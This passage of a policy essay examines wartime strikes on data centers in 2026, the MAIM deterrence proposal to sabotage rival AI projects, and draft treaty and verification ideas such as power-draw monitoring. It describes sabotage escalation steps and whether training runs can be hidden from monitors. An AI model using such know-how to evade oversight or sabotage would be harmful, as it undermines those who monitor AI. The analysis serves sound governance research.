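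The defending side must also take feasible steps to keep civilians and their property out of danger, which for data centers means separating military work from civilian work. South Korea built a data center for its defense ministry alone, so a North Korean cyberattack on it in 2017 left civilian services untouched. Israel argues that its own facilities cannot match the computing power of the big commercial clouds. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in a war.

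### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain data center.

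The two direct hits started fires and cut the power, and the firefighting did further damage. Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones so that one can fail without the others. Two went offline at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Customers lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. In September Amazon said it could not restore the data and other resources at two of the sites, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story.

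Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. If that was literally the purpose, the attack was unlawful, because an attacker has to establish what a building does before striking it. The lawyers writing in Just Security think it more likely that Iran suspected the centres were being used for military purposes.

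No public evidence shows that any army was using the three sites. The Pentagon generally makes its cloud contractors keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, which makes it less likely that the sites held American secrets. It is more plausible that someone ran military AI there, since armies want computing close to the fighting to avoid delays. The strikes were illegal if nobody was running military AI there or about to. Otherwise, their legality depends on facts that neither Amazon nor the armies have published. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) similarly concludes that commercial data centers supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

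The attacks continued through the spring, and Iran was not the only attacker. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to Georgia Tech. The digital-rights group SMEX cites reports of at least two such strikes in the city, one on a site linked to the Revolutionary Guards. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies that included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The next day a drone hit Amazon in Bahrain again, and on 2 April Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai.

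### Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine had damaged a data center in occupied Prymorsk by February 2026. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders' Data Center and Airbase* quotes Ukraine's drone forces as saying that such strikes disrupt Russian command and logistics. Russia began a larger campaign in mid-September, hitting data centers in Ukraine and interrupting internet service and television. The Russian defense ministry said the Ukrainian military used the data centers it targeted, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026).

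Ukraine replied with five strikes in eleven days. Its drones hit data centers belonging to the technology group Yandex at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. On 14 October they hit a data center at Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its two leading AI developers. On 18 October they hit one in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. The drones' maker said it had disabled several modules at Kaluga, a site designed for 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

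These were the first attacks on sites that matter mainly for AI. The three Yandex centers housed all of the company's working supercomputers, and Sberbank planned to start Russia's biggest supercomputer at Balakovo in 2027, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story on KSL. Reuters wrote that the strikes appeared to target Russia's effort to catch up in AI. Neither company has said whether its supercomputers were damaged. Sanctions would make any damaged chips slow to replace, and most of the experts the Associated Press consulted expected repairs to take months or years.

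The strikes immediately disrupted banking, online shopping and ride-hailing for civilians, though Sberbank said all its services were running normally. Some arbitration courts postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases. Ukraine had reduced its own exposure by keeping critical data on servers in allied countries, which Russian law forbids Russian companies to do.

Ukraine justified the campaign as a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Retaliation is a weak legal ground, because Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects and binds both countries. Slowing a rival's AI industry does not justify strikes either, unless that industry is contributing to the fighting. The strikes were lawful only if the Russian army used the sites and the harm to civilians was not excessive. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines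 the reasons both governments have offered.

The Balakovo data center stands near the Balakovo nuclear power plant and draws its electricity from it. Article 56 also covers military objectives near a nuclear power station if attacking them could cause a release from the station, so the data center's location may make it the only AI data center that the article protects. Neither the plant nor a nearby hydroelectric station reported damage.

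### The proposal to keep AI sites open to attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most discussed proposal on the security of AI data centers, which depends on the data centers staying vulnerable to attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

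They describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a state with sole control of such a system could develop weapons that left its rivals helpless, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would face ruin in both cases, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each government, expecting this, would hesitate to race ahead.

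Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run, continue with open cyberattacks and end with physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They want data centers built in remote places, where a strike would not endanger a city. They also want an understanding that governments will not fortify the sites, and inspections that would let a government show that its project was harmless.

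*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends attacks on AI data centers as self-defense, arguing that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression. It compares the idea to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The UN Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack, and building a computer system is not obviously one. Israel also claimed self-defense when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

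An earlier proposal would have used such strikes to enforce a treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called in *TIME* for an international halt to advanced AI development. He wrote that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes. MAIM, by contrast, could begin without an agreement.

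### Would the threat work?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat of attack is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that there are fewer targets and that they are less protected. They say that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most AI companies have lax security.

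Ukraine's October strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centers are vulnerable. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data center, but drones put three out of action in four days. A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center. But Ukraine borders Russia and was already at war with it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, accepts that large training runs might be easy to sabotage but doubts that governments would be willing to do it, because destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations.

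Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence had an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

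That example gives their argument only limited support, because everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out a country, while a rival would need spies or inspectors to learn of automated research inside a company's buildings. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too short a time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would allow earlier limits with a wider margin. Their answer depends on inspections that no government has yet agreed to.

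Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government that stops its project to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on defending its sites and could keep its project safer by avoiding the riskiest methods. Their reply is reasonable, but it supports only the smaller claim that the threat would slow a rival down.

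The sharpest disagreement is over whether MAIM would be stable. Mazarr argues that it reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike would fail because the other could always hit back. MAIM relies instead on a standing threat to strike first, and he expects that uncertainty about the other side's progress would make each side almost paranoid. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM was always a doctrine of preemption and should not be judged as one of retaliation. They argue that the race for superintelligence creates the danger, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it.

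The comparison that MAIM's proponents draw with Iran is awkward because MAIM needs both inspections and the threat of attack, and in Iran the attacks ended inspection of the bombed sites. The threat might work better if nobody had to carry it out.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that MAIM can work only if the key governments already believe in it, and that it would probably not last, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what an AI project requires. It also accepts that deterrence could buy time to solve technical problems, and that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of war too.

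### Proposals to protect data centers

No government appears to have proposed a treaty against attacking AI data centers. Existing proposals come mostly from researchers and humanitarian bodies and are mainly about civilian services.

In *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, Inverarity (2026) responds to the Gulf strikes by calling for an international legal framework to protect data centers and seabed cables. Because the argument is based on how much civilians depend on this infrastructure, it would apply more strongly to a data center that runs a bank's software than to one that only trains AI models.

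The ICRC has made a more limited request, for the problem to be studied. According to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, it recommended that working groups in the UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on cyber security, examine how to better protect civilian digital infrastructure, including data centers that military operations may endanger. The forum's focus on cyber security is also a poor match for the attacks of 2026, in which drones did the worst damage.

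The closest existing UN norm also covers only cyber operations. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed that states should not use such operations to damage one another's critical infrastructure. The norm is voluntary, and each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical, so a government could designate its AI data centers at any time. The norm would then cover cyberattacks on them, but not missile strikes.

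The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, an electronic version of the red cross on an ambulance, to identify the computers of medical and humanitarian organizations. Nearly 160 technology companies have pledged to support it, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The emblem could show hackers that a server belongs to a hospital, but it would not protect the rest of the data center, and an AI company's own servers would not qualify for it.

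Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington could adopt the commitment as official doctrine, be open about its military posture, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that China does not fear subjugation. The two countries could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

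Mazarr does not expect the promise to hold by itself, because the two governments trust each other too little. The plan adds close intelligence on foreign AI programs, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and resilience, which Mazarr considers the most important part. For data centers, resilience means hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening them, and building spares. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI infrastructure that could survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by attacking.

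Much of Mazarr's case assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces sudden defeat. If one government believed that the other was about to pull far ahead, the pledge would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. The physical defenses would remain, but Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's decision to harden its sites and refuse inspection as confirmation of hostile intent.

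## Which of the Geneva disputes would return in talks on AI data centers?

A treaty against attacks on AI data centers would have to settle most of what Contact Group B left open. No published author appears to have applied the Geneva drafts to data centers, so the comparison is an inference from the two records. The closest published idea is in the Stimson Center's *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, where the nuclear-policy scholar Toby Dalton suggested that an updated India-Pakistan agreement could set a precedent for promises covering "other types of critical facilities".

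### Object or act

Delegates discussing AI data centers would not have to argue again about whether one treaty should cover both a type of weapon and a type of attack. Sweden could call an attack on a reactor radiological warfare because it might contaminate land as a radiological weapon might. Bombing a data center would not spread radioactive material, so supporters of a ban would have no weapons treaty to attach it to.

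Linkage would probably return in another form, because the reason to attack an AI project is to stop the work inside it. A government that feared a rival's training runs would want limits on them in return for a promise not to bomb the building. That bargain makes more sense than the one in Geneva, because agreed limits on training would remove one motive for bombing a data center, while a ban on dirty bombs would not have made anyone less likely to bomb a reactor.

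Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted their policies into types, such as on-site inspections, chip registries and kill switches. None of the types is a promise not to attack compliant sites, perhaps because the paper was about enforcement. Such a promise would be easy to offer and could encourage a reluctant country to admit inspectors. But limits on AI training would be very hard to negotiate, and a ban on attacks that depended on them would have to wait.

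### Special or general law

Opponents in Geneva could point to Article 56 and ask what a new rule would add. No such article protects data centers, but the general law already forbids attacks on a data center with no military use. A new rule would therefore matter most for sites that armed forces use, or that an enemy suspects they use.

Protecting all commercial data centers from attack is a lot to ask, because armies increasingly depend on commercial clouds. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes StormCloud, a system that Microsoft and Amazon have been developing with Britain's defense ministry since 2021 to connect soldiers, ships, drones and software that identifies targets. NATO signed a cloud contract with Google in November 2025, and Google and Amazon have a $3.3 billion deal to supply cloud servers to Israel's military and financial sector.

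Article 56 protects even some military objectives, which governments accepted because a burst dam or a melted reactor core could kill large numbers of civilians. Losing a data center would harm civilians mainly by cutting off services. That harm could be serious if hospitals and banks rely on the site, but it would be close to nothing if the site only trains models. The humanitarian argument is therefore weakest for the sites that MAIM's proponents would threaten. Protecting those sites would need a different argument, that attacks on them could start a war between great powers.

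The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed a global cyber treaty on critical infrastructure. It expected governments to resist binding prohibitions and saw more promise in duties to improve cybersecurity. Governments might well accept such duties more easily, but these would not protect data centers from drone attacks.

### Which sites

Contact Group B struggled to distinguish civilian reactors from military ones, but nobody disputed where a reactor was. A data center's boundary, by contrast, is a matter of convention. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs the largest sites, usually treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. Under that definition, bombing a building that runs office software 8 km from a training cluster would count as attacking the cluster's data center.

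A data center's owner and user are often different companies. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A data center's size doesn't reveal its purpose either. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Many large sites must therefore be used for something other than building frontier models.

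A data center can also change its purpose much faster than a reactor. The same chips can run a bank's chatbot in the morning and sort drone footage for an army in the afternoon. Under a definition based on purpose, a site's classification would have to change with its use. A physical description, such as the power supply and type of chip, would stay accurate for longer, which favors Sweden's method of protecting sites for what they contain.

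### What threshold

The Geneva draft's limits in megawatts and becquerels had a basis in physics. A 10-megawatt reactor builds up about the same stock of fission products today as it did in 1990, but computing power is not as firmly linked to danger.

Lawmakers have so far counted the operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American export framework that was soon withdrawn used 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

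Those figures are already becoming less useful. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported a California AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

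A count of operations also describes a model rather than a building, which is what a ban on attacks has to describe. The table shows how long three sites would need to reach each figure. It gives their size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak. The sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten, Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), and Epoch AI's catalog.

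| Site | H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site of about 10 megawatts | 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| Huawei's Horinger campus, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 4 days | 36 days |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 2 days |

All three could pass either figure within a year, so a threshold in operations would not distinguish them. A threshold in megawatts would, and outsiders could check it, but it would need frequent revision because the power capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

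The choice of power threshold would also favor one country over another, as it did in Geneva. At 500 megawatts, the rule would cover at least five American sites and probably no Chinese ones, since Horinger is among China's largest and has about 286 megawatts. At 10 megawatts, it could cover hundreds of sites in China alone. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, or about 24 megawatts each on average.

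One alternative to counting operations is loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a basis for common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Even if loss works as a limit on models, it cannot help decide which buildings to protect.

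An outdated threshold would do less damage in a ban on attacks than in a limit on training. A protection threshold that is too low makes armies avoid attacking some unimportant buildings, which is less harmful than letting dangerous models escape a training limit that is too high.

### Who certifies peaceful use

The delegates in Geneva already had the IAEA and could argue about how much to rely on it. No international agency inspects data centers, so governments would have to create one or find another way to check them.

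Location and size are the easiest things to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, mostly because of their cooling equipment. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye estimated the power supply from the number, type and size of the cooling units. They also saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower and signs of moving fans, which suggested the buildings were in use. Their estimate of the computing power inside was much rougher, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not reveal who is using it, because customers can connect from anywhere.

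A site's power use gives a clue to whether it is training a model. During training, thousands of chips compute together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Answering users' requests produces no steady rhythm, because requests arrive at random.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this pattern. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, their method detected at least 96% of them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They found that hiding a run successfully usually required much more computing. Their power data were simulated, though, and other work with a similar cycle would also trigger the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation and financial modeling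 among the tasks that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish from AI training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a real chip to distinguish training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This requires a probe at the chip, so the operator would have to let inspectors in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data center, so that the operator could later prove it had run only the jobs it declared. The proposal leaves governments to decide which jobs to allow.

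None of these methods would show whether a job was peaceful. A model that summarizes intercepted phone calls uses power in much the same way as one that summarizes invoices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes established ways to confirm where chips are, such as live video tours of a data center. It offers less for checking what the chips are doing, only comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business and new kinds of audits of cloud providers.

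The Geneva objection that safeguards could not verify a facility's purpose applies more strongly to data centers, which contain nothing as easy to account for as uranium. The arms researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that even after the Gulf strikes, it was very hard to know what military work, if any, the Amazon sites had been doing.

Companies could report on themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported how it divides its computing power and said it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. But a foreign general would have little reason to rely on evaluators an American company had invited.

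A test of peaceful use would also burden different countries than it did in Geneva. At the time of those talks, most states without nuclear weapons already had inspectors at their nuclear facilities. No country has admitted international inspectors to AI data centers, so the United States and China would both have to open sites they regard as strategic or leave them unprotected.

### Whether to publish a list

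A register of data centers would probably reveal less than the register of nuclear facilities, because Epoch AI already publishes the names, owners, power and estimated chip numbers of the largest sites. Its catalog includes Horinger, which it listed without Huawei's help.

The public record is thinner for smaller sites and for China. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it had traced most of the chips to a company. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The United States would therefore learn more about China from a full register than China would learn about the United States, which gives China a reason to refuse.

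Governments could limit the risk by listing only each data center's location and power in a register, because exact chip numbers and the names of military customers would be far more useful to an attacker. Balents (2026) recounts in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards named dozens of American companies' facilities as targets even without a register.

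The dispute over whether a no-strike list could serve as a target list would be more open than in Geneva, because some researchers want a list of data centers in order to keep attacks possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests tracking all AI chips and prohibiting data centers in bunkers or on submarines, so that no country could hide a project from sabotage. A treaty against attacks would start with much the same list. Few governments would hand over coordinates before they knew whether the others meant to protect the sites or attack them.

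### Which forum

Horibe thinks the Conference on Disarmament is unlikely to produce new rules on nuclear facilities, since it has negotiated no treaty for decades. Horibe suggests choosing carefully among bodies such as the General Assembly and the IAEA, or regional or bilateral agreements, and having like-minded states settle their differences first. This advice applies at least as well to data centers, though they have no equivalent of the IAEA.

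The UN's Global Mechanism on cyber security is poorly suited to addressing missile strikes, but UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes it as a place where governments and companies could discuss protecting shared infrastructure.

A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the largest sites, but those two countries need it less than others do. West Point's Modern War Institute observes that most of their data centers lie within their own borders, which gives the sites some protection. Smaller host countries such as the United Arab Emirates are more exposed and have less to offer in return, much like the Group of 21 in Geneva. A bilateral agreement would also not have covered the Iranian, Russian or Ukrainian attacks of 2026.

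### An adapted draft article

The 1990 clauses can be rewritten for data centers as follows. Square brackets mark alternatives, as they did in the coordinator's record.

1. Each party undertakes never under any circumstances to attack an AI data center on the register.
2. An attack is any act by a state, physical or digital, that damages an AI data center, interrupts or degrades its work, or injures anyone working there, and any act meant to do so. This includes acts against the power, cooling and data connections on which the center depends. Refusing to supply chips, electricity or software is not an attack.
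3. A data center qualifies if it stands on land, is designed to supply at least [10] [100] megawatts to its computers, and uses most of that power for AI chips. Protection starts [when construction begins] [when the center starts operating].
4. [Protection stops while armed forces use the center.] [The use of the center does not affect its protection.]

The undertaking follows Geneva's ban on attacking listed sites. It has no equivalent of the ban on releases, since a data center has nothing to release. Paragraph 2 mentions power because *Superintelligence Strategy* lists attacks on a data center's power plant as a possible step in escalation. The paragraph excludes refusals to supply because the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China and would never sign a text that called this an attack. The broad wording of 1990 also covered refusals to supply, but this mattered less in the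 Geneva talks.

Paragraph 2 would prohibit nearly every form of sabotage that MAIM relies on, including covert interference that degrades a training run. It would not prohibit stealing a model, because the original would keep working. MAIM's proponents would reject the draft as written because it bans so much sabotage. They might accept a version that covered only physical attacks, since they prefer to stop projects with cyberattacks and regard strikes as a last resort. That version would have forbidden all the drone attacks of 2026 if the states involved had joined and registered the sites.

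It might not last, however. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. The ban on physical attacks would then forbid the only option left, just when a frightened government most wanted it.

### Four test cases

The table applies the draft to four invented sites.

| Site | Large enough? | Protected if military use ends protection? | Protected if use does not matter? |
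|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud site, 60 megawatts, with some military customers | At 10 megawatts only | Not while armed forces use it | Yes, at 10 megawatts |
| Training cluster under construction, 800 megawatts planned | At both thresholds | Only if protection starts with construction | Only if protection starts with construction |
| Government laboratory, 30 megawatts, designing weapons | At 10 megawatts only | No | Yes, at 10 megawatts |
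| One model in training across ten sites of 8 megawatts each | No, unless the sites count as one | No, unless the sites count as one | No, unless the sites count as one |

Commercial cloud sites pose the worst problem. If military use ends a site's protection, an attacker has to judge whether armed forces are using the building. The general law already requires that, so the treaty would add almost nothing. If military use does not end protection, armies have a strong reason to move their computing into protected buildings. A compromise would be to keep military work in separate buildings and register only the buildings without it. Companies would have to reorganize their clouds to do this, and foreign governments could not easily confirm that they had.

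Unfinished data centers would revive the dispute over Osirak, but the Geneva drafters' reason for excluding reactors that had never run would not apply to them. If protection began only when a site started operating, a rival would again have a reason to attack before then. Sites are also built in stages. At Horinger, three buildings were running in November 2026 while a fourth, apparently complete, was not, and a strike on the idle building could easily damage the others. Protection from the start of construction is clearly better, but developers in China can build 100 megawatts in 12 months, so a register that governments updated once a year could miss most of a project.

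The government laboratory resembles Israel's Dimona reactor. If the treaty protected only data centers with no military use, a country would leave the laboratory off the register, because it would not let foreigners check what its weapons designers were computing. If the treaty protected data centers regardless of use, it would protect part of an enemy's weapons program, which the nuclear powers seem to have been unwilling to accept in Geneva. Such laboratories may also do climate research on the same machines, and outsiders could not tell how the work was divided.

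Training spread across several sites would fall outside the draft treaty. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that big data centers will eventually stop being necessary for advancing AI. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, though Introl is a vendor, so the figure deserves caution. Counting linked sites as one would bring them under the treaty, along with thousands of kilometers of cable. But Koopmanschap and Barten find that as sites get smaller, hidden sites are the first thing inspectors would fail to detect. The owner may not mind going without the treaty's protection, since ten scattered buildings are harder to destroy than one.

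### Harder or easier than reactors?

Because data centers contain no radioactive material, a ban on attacking them would be harder to agree on but easier to draft. At Geneva, governments that disagreed about much else shared an interest in preventing fallout, and a burning data center does not threaten the country downwind. But drafters would not have to define mass destruction or argue about containment buildings, because they could forbid the attack itself, whatever its consequences.

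Private ownership mostly makes a rule harder to achieve. A company chooses its customers, and the government that signed the treaty may not know who they are. AI companies usually keep the computing behind their models secret for competitive reasons, so they would resist a detailed register. At the Gulf sites, the host government would have had to make the request, but an American company would have held the information. Private ownership also gives a cloud site more potential defenders than a national reactor has. In the Emirates, Amazon, its home government, its local customers and the host country all had something to lose.

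Fast construction makes thresholds and lists go out of date quickly, but it also makes an attack less valuable. Israel could expect its attack to set Iraq's reactor program back by years. A country with access to chips might replace a data center much sooner, so a rival would give up less by promising not to strike. This would not hold for a country that sanctions keep from buying chips.

The greatest obstacle is that some rivals may want to keep the option to strike. No government is known to have said this during the Geneva talks, but well-known strategists in AI policy publicly recommend keeping that option. A government that thought it was about to lose its independence to a superintelligent system would also be unlikely to keep a promise not to attack. This objection applies mainly to the largest training clusters. A treaty limited to cloud sites that do no large-scale training would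 avoid most of it, and power meters may be able to detect such training. The treaty would protect banks and hospitals but leave out the sites the great powers are most likely to fight over.
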